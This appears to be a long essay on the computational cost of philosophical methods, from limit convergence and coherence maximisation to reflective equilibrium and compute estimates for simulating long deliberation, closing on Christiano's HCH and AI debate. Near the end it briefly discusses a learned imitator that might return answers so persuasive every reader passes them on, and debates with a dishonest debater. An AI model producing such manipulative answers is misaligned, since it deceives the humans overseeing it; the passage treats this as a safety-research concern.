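Schmidhuber proved that no general test can determine whether a program's output eventually settles, even if the test may revise its answers. The proof adapts the argument that no algorithm solves the halting problem. If a machine $U$ were such a test, someone could write a program $D$ that keeps changing its output while $U$'s current answer about $D$ is "settles", and leaves its output alone while the answer is "never settles". Whichever answer $U$ ends on would then be wrong. The theorem only rules out a test that works for all programs, so we could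 still find out whether a particular method converges, but we would need an argument about that method.

Convergence also depends on the question. Kelly and Glymour, in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, took the view that scientific inquiry eventually answers every clear question and worked out when this is achievable. Glymour later applied such methods to the organisation of the mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Researchers can try to work out which mental modules are connected by observing which abilities people have and which they lose after brain damage, but no amount of this evidence can distinguish some possible arrangements from each other. Jeffrey Bub then showed that, under certain restrictive assumptions about the connections, some method always identifies the right arrangement. Philosophers could gain in the same way from shared assumptions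 that rule out enough possibilities, but they often disagree about those assumptions.

Even when a question can be answered in the limit, a sensible-looking method may fail to answer it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, either all swans are white with finitely many exceptions, or all are black with finitely many exceptions. No finite set of observations refutes either hypothesis, because believers can always count the awkward swans as exceptions. People who give up a hypothesis only when the evidence contradicts it may therefore hold the wrong one forever. They would converge on the right one if they instead switched whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far were the other colour. Philosophers can often keep a theory by treating an awkward case as an exception or accepting its odd implication. If they abandon theories only when they find contradictions, they might never converge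 on the right one, even though another method would.

### What convergence justifies

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked extensively on what methods without a stopping signal can achieve. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* compares the halting problem, which asks whether a computation will never halt, with David Hume's problem of induction, which asks whether bread will never cease to nourish. In both cases a single event could show that the answer is no, but no finite number of observations could show that it is yes. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly (2003) recommends treating uncomputable formal problems the way many philosophers treat scientific inquiry, as an unending process that reaches the truth without showing when it has done so.

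If this is right, the lack of a stopping signal isn't a special defect of philosophy. On the faculty page *Kevin T. Kelly*, Kelly borrows from computer science the principle that a procedure is justified if we can prove that no other method could do better. By that standard we may reasonably use the halting machine, because no algorithm solves the halting problem and also signals when its answers are final. To justify a philosophical method in the same way, we would have to prove that it converges on the right answers and that no method can do better, and nobody has proved either. For all we know, some philosophical questions have a method that signals when it has finished, and others have no method that converges at all.

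Lin discusses a different objection, from Rudolf Carnap, that the long run may be too long and that a rule about the long run doesn't determine what we should believe now. For example, a halting machine could print "stops" for the first trillion steps of every program, only then begin to follow the usual method, and still converge on the right answer every time.

Lin replies that we can require a method not only to converge but also never to give up a true answer once it has one. If a program stops after two trillion steps, the odd machine starts with the true answer "stops", switches to "runs forever" after a trillion steps, and later has to switch back. The usual method never abandons a true answer. Lin proves a corresponding result about ravens. A method that converges and never gives up the truth can't conclude from seeing only black ravens that some raven isn't black. So a requirement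 about the long run can limit what we may believe now.

We still can't tell from this how likely today's belief is to be true. After a year, "runs forever" is the right guess about both the cubes and the fourth powers, for the same reason, but one of the two guesses is false. Suppes (1998), in *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, calls it an "extravagant thesis" that computability should replace probability as the central concept in accounts of scientific inference. Suppes has a point when it comes to people who have to act. A government deciding this year whether to protect insects from suffering needs to know how likely the prevailing view of insects is to be wrong, and it can't learn that from a proof that philosophers will eventually get it right.

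## The computing cost of philosophical methods

A method that provably reaches the truth eventually may still require too much computation to run. Researchers have written formal versions of several philosophical methods, such as checking views for consistency or adjusting principles to fit judgements, and for some of these they have proved how fast the required computation can grow with the size of the problem.

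### Checking beliefs for consistency

At a minimum, a set of beliefs should be consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. If the beliefs consist of simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a truth table can test this, because they are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for twenty billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. He found that it could not finish the table for 138 logically independent beliefs, and argued that we therefore can't demand perfect consistency of people before we call them rational.

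A proton is about $10^{-15}$ metres across, so light crosses it in about $3.3 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds. Twenty billion years is about $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds, which gives the machine time to check $1.9 \times 10^{41}$ rows. That is slightly more than $2^{137}$, so it can check 137 beliefs but not 138. With current figures for the proton's size and the universe's age, the limit drops to 135. A machine that had checked one row every Planck time (about $5 \times 10^{-44}$ seconds, the shortest time meaningful in present physics) since the Big Bang would have reached only 202.

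But a truth table is one of the slowest correct methods. If each belief is a condition on at most three simple statements, the problem is 3-SAT, and before this October the best method with a guarantee took roughly $1.31^n$ steps for $n$ statements. Cherniak's machine could have handled about 350 statements that way. The October algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis doesn't help here, because if we set its hidden constant to 1, it becomes faster than the older method only at about $2^{560}$ statements. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

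The programs people use in practice have no good guarantee. They rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The program guesses that a statement is true, works out the consequences, and, when it reaches a contradiction, identifies the guesses that caused it. It then adds a condition that forbids that combination of guesses. Fortnow predicts on the blog Computational Complexity that the October algorithm "will never beat CDCL".

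In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used programs of this sort to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue leaves some $a$, $b$ and $c$ with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all the same colour. This was in effect a consistency check on 7,825 simple statements, and the number of rows in the truth table would have had 2,356 digits. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores.

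The same programs can fail on problems that look trivial. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind CDCL needs exponentially many steps to show that $n+1$ pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are $n$ holes. So the number of beliefs is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to check them, and it's unclear whether checking a real person's beliefs would be more like the coloured-numbers problem or the pigeon problem.

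Many philosophical beliefs also contain "all" or "some", as in "all suffering is bad". Church and Turing proved that no general algorithm can decide whether a set of such beliefs is consistent, though philosophers often find contradictions among a few of them easily.

### Maximising coherence

If the check finds a contradiction, it doesn't tell us what to give up. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) proposed a method for deciding this in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*. They start with a set of elements that we can accept or reject, such as principles, judgements or hypotheses. Some pairs fit together and have a positive constraint, which we satisfy by accepting both or rejecting both. Other pairs clash and have a negative constraint, which we satisfy by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected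 elements that satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

Here is a small example of the kind of case that ethicists argue about, with every constraint given a weight of 1.

- U: "Do whatever saves the most lives."
- K: "Never kill one person to save others."
- T: "Divert the runaway tram so that it kills one person and not five."
- S: "A surgeon must not kill one patient to save five."

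U fits T, and K fits S. U clashes with S, K clashes with T, and the two principles clash with each other. Accepting U and T and rejecting the rest satisfies all five constraints, and so does accepting K and S and rejecting the rest. A constraint depends only on whether two elements are treated the same way, so swapping the accepted and rejected sets never changes the score. Something outside the score has to break the tie. Huntsman (2025), in *Coherence-driven inference for cybersecurity*, recommends giving priority to direct observations and firm prior conclusions.

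We can do this by adding an element that we always accept, "our firm judgements", and linking it to T and to S with positive constraints of weight $w$ each. Accepting one principle and its matching judgement now scores $5 + w$, while accepting both judgements and one of the principles scores $3 + 2w$. So if $w$ is below 2 we should give up a judgement, and if it is above 2 we should keep both and accept a principle that clashes with one of them. Somebody has to supply the value of $w$.

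Thagard and Verbeurgt's simplest algorithm scores every possible division and picks the best. This is nearly the same as the imaginary method for ethics that scores every combination of a hundred principles, and they call a problem with a hundred propositions small. Elijah Millgram had suspected in 1991 that no fast method exists, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the problem is NP-hard. Their proof uses MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem that asks how to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If we turn each point into an element and each link into a negative constraint of weight 1, the links between the groups are exactly the satisfied constraints. A fast method for coherence would therefore also solve MAX-CUT quickly.

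The problem is hard only when constraints conflict. If some division satisfies every constraint, we can find it almost immediately by accepting one element and following the constraints from there. If the constraints have equal weight and even the best division violates $k$ of them, known algorithms find that division in roughly $2^k m^2$ steps, where $m$ is the number of constraints, counting each positive one twice. With 1,000 beliefs, $m = 5{,}000$ and twenty unavoidable violations, that takes about seven hours at a billion steps a second. With a hundred violations, the calculation is infeasible. Complexity theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the explosive growth in running time depends on one quantity that may be small even when the problem is large. It is therefore easier to find the best division of a million beliefs with few conflicts than of a few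 hundred beliefs with conflicts throughout.

Exact methods have also improved a lot for problems of moderate size. Franz Rendl, Giovanni Rinaldi and Angelika Wiegele reported in 2010 that their program routinely solved densely linked MAX-CUT problems with a hundred points. So people can already solve many coherence problems of the size Thagard and Verbeurgt used to show that exhaustive search is hopeless.

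### The 0.878 limit and the Unique Games Conjecture

For larger problems we can settle for a division with a score close to the best. Assigning each element by coin toss satisfies half the total weight on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method for MAX-CUT in the 1990s, and Verbeurgt extended it to coherence in *Approximation of some AI problems*.

The method first represents each element as an arrow of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, instead of accepting or rejecting it. A negative constraint between two arrows at an angle $\theta$ adds a fraction $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ of its weight to the score, which is none of it if they point the same way and all of it if they point in opposite directions. Computers can find the highest-scoring arrangement of arrows quickly. Its score is at least as high as that of any division into accepted and rejected elements,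 because every such division is an arrangement in which all the arrows lie along one line.

The method then cuts the space in two with a random plane through the centre, accepts every element on one side and rejects every element on the other. The plane separates two arrows with probability $\theta/\pi$. For each constraint, we can compare the chance of satisfying it with what it earned in the relaxed score:

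$$\frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2}.$$

This ratio is smallest, at 0.878, when the angle is about 134 degrees, where the chance is 0.742 and the relaxed score is 0.845. Positive constraints give the same minimum. So the division satisfies, on average, at least 87.8% of the weight that the best division satisfies.

For decades nobody knew whether a fast method could guarantee more. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier proof showed only that beating 16/17, or about 94.1%, is NP-hard. A possible answer came from the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b$, where the numbers wrap around after some fixed $p$, as hours do on a clock. The conjecture was that for a large enough $p$ it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations in a system where some solution satisfies 99%. Buhai, Ghoshal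 and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, describe how Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell showed that the Goemans–Williamson method is the best possible if the conjecture is true.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in October. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies many optimisation problems stay NP-hard even if we only want to do slightly better than methods like the one with the arrows. Moshkovitz told him that the release also includes proofs for MAX-CUT and related problems that don't rely on the conjecture. Since MAX-CUT is a special case of coherence, no fast method for coherence can guarantee more than 87.8% of the best score on every problem unless P = NP.

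Fast algorithms can do slightly better than 0.878 when each element has few constraints. Buhai and colleagues give one that beats 0.878 by an amount roughly proportional to $1/d$, where $d$ is the largest number of constraints on any element, and prove that no fast algorithm can do much better. Theirs covers weighted problems of exactly the form that Thagard and Verbeurgt describe. Fast algorithms can also do better on nearly coherent views. If some division satisfies 99% of the weight, the method with the arrows satisfies about 93.6% on average.

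These percentages measure the score, though, and two divisions with nearly the same score can contain very different beliefs. In the example with the tram and the surgeon, let $w$ be 1.9. Rejecting one of the two judgements gives the best score, 6.9. Keeping both judgements gives 6.8, which is 98.6% of the best. With a guarantee of 87.8%, or of 98%, we still would not know whether to accept that the surgeon may kill the patient. Wright raises a related objection to the theory as an account of human thought in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*. If people use shortcuts, they aren't computing the function the theory attributes to them.

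An exact solution can still leave the important question unanswered. Huntsman used a language model to judge how well a set of propositions about two men, Bob and Dave, fitted together, then maximised coherence to predict whether Dave would fix the WiFi and whether he would complain. When the propositions included "Dave likes solving technical problems", three ways of dividing them into accepted and rejected tied for the best score. One accepted all the predictions, including the contradictory ones, and the other two disagreed about whether he would complain. Errors can also arise in building the network of constraints between propositions. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested this step in *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference*, and models such as o3-mini perfectly reconstructed sparse networks from prose only about half the time. For a problem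 with a few dozen propositions, getting the constraints right is a bigger worry than the computation.

### Weighing evidence and arguments

A philosopher may prefer to assign probabilities to claims instead of accepting or rejecting them. Doing this fully for $n$ yes-or-no claims takes a number for almost every combination of answers, which is over a billion numbers for thirty claims. A Bayesian network shortens the list by recording each claim's probabilities given only the few others it depends on directly. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating a probability from such a network is NP-hard. We can see why by building a 3-SAT question into a network that gives each of $n$ statements an independent 50% chance of being true. If $S$ is the claim that all the conditions hold, its probability is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$, which is above zero exactly when a solution exists.

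In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that, once we take evidence into account, it is NP-hard even to approximate the right probability to within a fixed margin smaller than 0.5. Suppose we learn that either $S$ is true or an unrelated event with prior probability $2^{-2n}$ has happened. If there is no solution, the probability of $S$ is still 0. If there is one, $S$ was at least $2^n$ times more likely than the other event, so its probability is now almost 1. An answer within the fixed margin would therefore tell us whether there is a solution. Someone who always answers "50%" is never off by more than 0.5, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller fixed margin on every problem.

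That example depends on astronomically unlikely evidence. If the evidence had a 1% chance of appearing, we could simulate the network 100,000 times, keep the thousand or so runs in which it appeared, and estimate the probability to within about three percentage points. Exact calculation is also fast when the network is nearly a tree, which theorists measure by its treewidth. For a treewidth of $w$, the work is roughly the number of claims times $2^{w+1}$, so a thousand claims with a treewidth of 10 need only about two million steps. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that fast inference requires a small treewidth, but their proof assumed the exponential time hypothesis and so lost its support this October.

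Philosophers also deal with arguments whose strength nobody can quantify. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a network in which arguments attack one another. A set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

- A: "Only consequences matter, and this lie will do harm."
- B: "Consequences don't matter, and lying is always wrong."
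- C: "Nobody will mind, so Ann may lie."
- D: "Ann should tell the truth."

Suppose arguments A and B attack each other, both attack C, and C attacks D. The largest defensible sets are A with D and B with D, so we can accept D without deciding between A and B. A method that needs much less computation starts with the unattacked arguments and adds whatever they defend, but it accepts nothing here because every argument has an attacker.

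D belongs to every largest defensible set exactly when every defensible set either contains D or can be extended to one that does. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding whether an argument meets this condition is complete for $\Pi_2\mathsf{P}$, the mirror image of the class $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$ for debates with two statements. Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres had shown in 1996 that deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one such set is NP-complete.

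| Question | Worst case | Proved by | Easier when |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the exact probability of a claim? | NP-hard | Cooper | The network is nearly a tree |
| What is it to within a margin below 0.5, given evidence? | NP-hard | Dagum and Luby | The evidence was fairly likely |
| Does some largest defensible set contain this argument? | NP-complete | Dimopoulos and Torres | The attacks form a nearly tree-like network |
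| Do all of them contain it? | $\Pi_2\mathsf{P}$-complete | Dunne and Bench-Capon | The attacks form a nearly tree-like network |

Solvers can now handle many networks with thousands of arguments. People would seldom list more than a few dozen arguments in a philosophical dispute, so sorting them takes little computing. But someone first has to specify which arguments attack which, and philosophers spend much of their time disputing whether one argument defeats another.

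### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together. John Rawls made the idea famous in ethics, and Thagard and Verbeurgt treat it as a coherence problem. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun gave a more detailed version in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), with a definite score and procedure.

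Their model starts with a list of $n$ statements and the arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the statements they accept or reject, and they may leave others open. A theory is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each pairing of commitments with a theory on three qualities, each with a maximum of 1.

- **Account** is $1 - (D/n)^2$. $D$ goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which the person has no view.
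- **Systematicity** is $1 - ((k-1)/m)^2$, where $k$ is the number of principles and $m$ is the number of statements that they imply, including themselves. A theory with one principle always scores 1.
- **Faithfulness** is $1 - (E/n)^2$, where $E$ is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed.

With the standard weights, the total is 0.35 times account plus 0.55 times systematicity plus 0.10 times faithfulness.

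The procedure alternates between picking the theory that scores best with the current commitments and picking the commitments that score best with that theory, until neither changes. Each step raises the score or leaves everything as it is, and there are finitely many combinations, so the procedure always stops. But it can stop before reaching the highest-scoring combination, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time.

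Suppose someone judges that it is wrong to hurt a dog, a cat or a crab for fun. We list eight statements: these three judgements, the same judgement about a fish, a pigeon and an octopus, and two principles. The mammal principle forbids hurting mammals for fun. The pain principle forbids hurting any animal that feels pain. We assume that all six animals do, so the pain principle implies everything else on the list.

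In the first step, both principles have a systematicity of 1, so only account matters. The mammal principle has a $D$ of 1.3, with 1 for failing to imply the judgement about the crab and 0.3 because the principle itself is new. The pain principle implies all three judgements but also five statements on which the person has no view, so its $D$ is $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. The procedure picks the mammal principle, and no other theory on the list does better. In the second step, keeping the judgement about the crab would lower account more than dropping it lowers faithfulness, so the person drops it. The remaining judgements fit the principle, so the procedure stops.

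| Final state | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal principle, judgement about the crab dropped | 1 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Pain principle, all judgements kept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure misses a perfect state, in which the person gives up nothing. This happens because the first step penalises the pain principle for covering cases the person hadn't considered, even though they could have accepted them all without loss. If they had also started with a view about the fish, the mammal principle's $D$ would have been 2.3 and the pain principle's 1.2, and the procedure would have found the perfect state. So the order in which examples come to mind can decide which moral theory someone ends up with.

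Researchers have since used simulations to study such failures across many artificial examples. In 2024, Andreas Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean compared the model with variants that score and search differently, including some that consider only positions close to the current one. These narrower searches need much less computation but have more places to get stuck. Freivogel's *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023) used simulations to study whether people who start from different judgements end up agreeing, and found no guarantee that they do.

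With eight statements, we could avoid the trap by checking everything. We can accept, reject or leave open each statement, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible positions. For a given theory, we can easily find the best commitments one statement at a time, so the slow part is going through the theories. With fifty statements there are up to $3^{50}$ theories, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, which would take 23 million years to check at a billion a second. We also have to work out what each theory implies, which in general is as hard as checking consistency.

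But philosophers usually want a theory with few principles. There are only 166,750 ways to choose up to three principles from fifty statements and their negations, and a computer could score all of those in moments. Limiting the size of the theory keeps the number of combinations manageable, at the risk of missing a better theory with four or more principles. The limit doesn't help if the right principle isn't on the list. In the example, somebody had to think of the pain principle before any search could find it, and the model has no step for coming up with new principles.

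### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) is the broadest survey of such results in ethics. It examines problems posed by consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), deontology (which judges them by rules and duties), and virtue ethics, which it connects with learning. Most of these problems are intractable, and some are undecidable. Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

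The survey introduces the subject with the example of a salad bar. Someone wants to make the best salad from thirty ingredients, but the taste of a combination may not follow from the taste of its parts. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, for example, may each be delicious but horrible together. There are $2^{30} - 1$ possible salads, so trying them all at one a second would take 34 years. A consequentialist choosing a plan faces the same difficulty, because the value of one act may depend on which other acts go with it.

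This example depends heavily on letting every combination have an arbitrary taste. If only pairs of ingredients interact, 30 single values and 435 pair values determine how every salad tastes. Finding the best salad is still NP-hard as the number of ingredients grows, but with 30 ingredients a laptop could check all of the roughly one billion salads in well under a minute. How hard an ethical problem is also depends on how much structure we assume, and a theorem about the unstructured version has little bearing on cases in which most acts don't affect one another.

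For consequentialism, Stenseke also relies on the difficulty of inferring causes from probabilities and of planning when an agent sees only part of a changing environment. For deontology, the difficulties come from very general rules, logic, and situations in which the right act depends on what others will do. For virtue ethics, they come from how much experience a learner may need. The theorems behind these claims are sound, and some, such as the undecidability of general logic, don't assume that P ≠ NP.

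Stenseke's conclusion follows if a "perfect" moral machine must be guaranteed to give the best answer to every possible case of every size. By that standard there can't be a perfect route planner either, yet researchers solved the Swedish touring problem. The theorems don't rule out a machine that always does the right thing in the situations it meets, and such a machine would satisfy most people's idea of moral perfection.

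The rules in a moral theory can also take little computation to follow. A machine that obeys "do not lie" needs to check whether it believes the sentence it is about to say is false, but it doesn't need to work out everything that follows from its moral code. Stenseke distinguishes strategies based on actions from those based on outcomes, and sees advantages in combining them. A deontologist could reasonably reply that the computationally demanding problems in the survey, such as testing a whole system of rules for consistency, need to be solved only once, by whoever writes the moral code.

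Stenseke thinks tractability should constrain what we can reasonably expect of limited agents who follow a given moral theory. If we accept that, a theory that required the impossible would need revising, and a machine could then be morally perfect by the revised theory's standard. A consequentialist who keeps the original theory as a criterion of rightness would disagree and say that the machine sometimes does wrong, though blamelessly. Complexity theory can't settle that disagreement.

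Stenseke's example of a case where speed matters is a self-driving ambulance. Suppose it has to find the best order for answering twenty calls. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, but a standard method needs only around $2^{20} \times 20^2$ steps, which takes less than half a second. The ambulance would be far more likely to go wrong because it lacked information about how badly each patient was hurt, or because its designers had the wrong view about who should come first, than because the calculation took too long.

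## The cost of simulating or imitating long deliberation

Before a computer can search for the most coherent view, somebody has to supply the principles, judgements and weights. Other proposals leave that to simulated or imagined people. They define the right answer to a philosophical question as whatever suitable people would conclude if they could think about it for long enough in good conditions. We can already describe such a procedure and estimate how much computing it would take.

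### Black-box and white-box approaches

Wei Dai distinguishes two ways to build an AI that does philosophy when its designers haven't solved the philosophical problems. In the white-box approach, the designers understand what doing philosophy consists of and give the AI an algorithm for it. In the black-box approach, they lack that understanding, and the AI relies on the minds of one or more human philosophers, for example by simulating them. Dai also allows for mixtures, in which designers with a partial understanding have the AI learn the rest from philosophers.

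White-box designers have to discover a lot about philosophy, and nobody can say how much computing power their algorithm would need, because nobody has it. Black-box designers don't have to discover anything about philosophy, but they need a way to copy or predict a person, and then enough computing power for every hour of that person's thought.

The white-box approach, like the black-box approach, may require studying a great deal of human deliberation. For example, many philosophers reject the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. They reject it because it seems wrong to them, although the argument for it is logically valid. An algorithm that reasoned as they do would need a model of what seems wrong to people, and building that model might require such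 study.

### Christiano's formalisation of indirect normativity

In 2012 the AI researcher Paul Christiano turned the black-box idea into a mathematical definition. Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI its values by describing a process that would identify them instead of listing them. Christiano's version starts with H, a mathematical description of one person's brain, and T, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. The imaginary person can run any program on T. They might begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community of colleagues, then think for as long as they like. At the end they output a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as high as possible. The person can use T to simulate the AI and base U on how they judge its behaviour.

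Christiano (2012) didn't consider the goal he proposed in *A formalization of indirect normativity* an adequate way to control an AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences. In the discussion under his post *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he considered having T stop any program that runs for too long, so that the person couldn't hang the computer by accident. But he wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long computations eventually, which rules out any fixed limit. Nobody can therefore say how much computing it would take to calculate U, though Christiano never meant the AI to calculate it.

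### A thousand philosophers for ten thousand years

A limited version is easier to price. Suppose we simulate a thousand philosophers for 10,000 years each, and a brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. A year has about $3.16 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the total is

$$1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times (3.16 \times 10^7) \times 10^{15} \approx 3 \times 10^{29} \text{ operations.}$$

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match their peak rate of 8-bit operations (*AI Chip Sales*). Based on the specification in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ of these a second. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at around 20 million H100s, or $4 \times 10^{22}$ operations a second. Together, these chips would finish the job in about three months. OpenAI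 had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and would have needed almost three years.

The brain figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought $10^{15}$ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain can do. His estimates from the brain's mechanisms ran from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, and he thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed.

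| Operations a second per brain | Total operations | World's AI chips | OpenAI's chips, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | 22 hours | 11 days |
| $10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 3 months | 3 years |
| $10^{17}$ | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | 25 years | 290 years |
| $10^{21}$ | $3 \times 10^{35}$ | 250,000 years | 2.9 million years |

The higher figures may be more relevant, because the black-box approach needs a particular person's judgement, and copying a person is harder than matching a brain's abilities. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a brain with a detailed electrical model of each neuron would take about $10^{22}$ operations a second. At that speed, the job would occupy the world's chips for 2.5 million years. Chips also rarely reach their peak rate, so all these times are too short. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock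 of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and three more years of such growth would reduce the 25-year job to less than a year.

A second difficulty is that each philosopher has to live through the 10,000 years in order. To finish in three months, the simulation must run 40,000 times faster than real time. If it updates the neurons once per simulated millisecond, each update has to finish in 25 nanoseconds. Light travels about 7.5 metres in that time, and each philosopher's share of the chips, equivalent to 20,000 H100s, would fill a hall much wider than that, so a signal could not cross the hall within one update. We could simulate ten million philosophers for a year with the same number of operations, but that would be a poor substitute if each argument has to build on the one before.

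Real people could do the deliberating instead. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then takes its time to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, thinks it fairly likely that we would need at least a hundred years, possibly thousands or millions, but probably not billions. These are guesses. Dai also sees a significant chance that we get lucky and have a pretty good future without so much philosophical progress.

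The world's chips could simulate a thousand philosophers, at $10^{15}$ operations a second each, for a century in less than a day. Simulating them for a million years would take 25 years. But simulating all eight billion of us for 10,000 years would take the same chips two million years. A long reflection by real people needs no simulation. Its main difficulties are the wait and persuading everyone to hold off on irreversible decisions. Dai remarks that, strategically, a hundred years isn't very different from thousands or millions. That seems right, because a government unwilling to wait ten years won't wait a hundred either.

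### Humans consulting copies of themselves

Christiano later proposed another definition of a person's enlightened judgement, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man named Hugh can question a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, which can consult further copies, and so on.

The process makes progress only if the questions become easier as they pass down, because nobody does any work if every Hugh forwards his question unchanged. A commenter described how Hugh could attack a mathematical conjecture this way. He sees that three simpler results would let him prove it, and asks a copy about each. Each copy does the same with its own question until the questions are easy enough to answer directly, and the copies then pass their answers back up.

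Another commenter asked what the hardest problem was that such a tree could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels. Christiano said roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass on references to large pieces of work, though he said that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether people can split hard problems into pieces that someone can handle without knowing the rest. Splitting problems this way seems especially doubtful in philosophy, where people often judge a premise by what it implies elsewhere.

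The table gives the computation needed if each copy of Hugh thinks for one day at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Christiano's tree has nine levels below the copy at the top.

| Levels below the top | People in the tree | Time on the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 110,000 | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 1.1 billion | 28 days |
| 15 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 77,000 years |
| 20 | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 7.7 billion years |

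Ten times as much computing would give the thousand philosophers ten times as many years but add only one level to Hugh's tree. Finishing the largest tree in 28 days would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ H100s. At 700 watts each, they would use roughly 8,000 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. But the tree avoids the problem of speed, because most of the people in it work at the same time and no chain of consultations is more than 21 people long.

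If many copies ask the same question, storing the answer could save a lot of computing. The commenter with the mathematical example expected that some results would be proved thousands of times in different branches. If the tree with $10^{20}$ people contained only a billion distinct questions, and we stored every answer, running it would take about 25 days. But we would have to recognise when two questions are the same, which is harder when each depends on the argument it came from.

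Christiano's other way to save computing is to imitate the tree. We would train a program to predict what Hugh would say after consulting that same program, so that each answer takes a few predictions instead of a whole tree. He notes that the result can't be more capable than the predictor, and suspects that it would be less capable. More than one program may also fit this description, and some of them may be bad. A commenter imagined one that always returns an answer so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it passes it on. Christiano replied that if such a solution exists, somebody has to rule it out.

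### What debate between AI systems saves

AI debate is a way to check the result of a huge tree without reading all of it. Alice states the top Hugh's answer and the ten answers it depends on, Bob disputes one of them, and they repeat this down the tree, as in the debate about counting primes. After twenty rounds, a human judge examines one consultation out of $10^{20}$. But the 2018 PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice has to know the right answers, and Bob has to know which of hers are wrong. If they can only find out by running the tree, debate saves the judge time but doesn't reduce the computation needed.

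Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the honest debater to a realistic amount of computation. Suppose a person with enough time could check a whole argument in $T$ steps, some of which need human judgement. As in the debate about the billion-gate circuit, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than $T$, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$.

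Human judges often disagree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. For example, Alice might be reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study she considers clearly flawed, and estimates that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

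The number of ratings needed grows with $K^2$, where $K$ limits how far small changes in people's judgements can shift the final result. Once $K$ reaches about $\sqrt{T}$, the protocol no longer reduces the number of ratings. With $K = 1$, the number doesn't grow with $T$, but the protocol as published still collects about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this.

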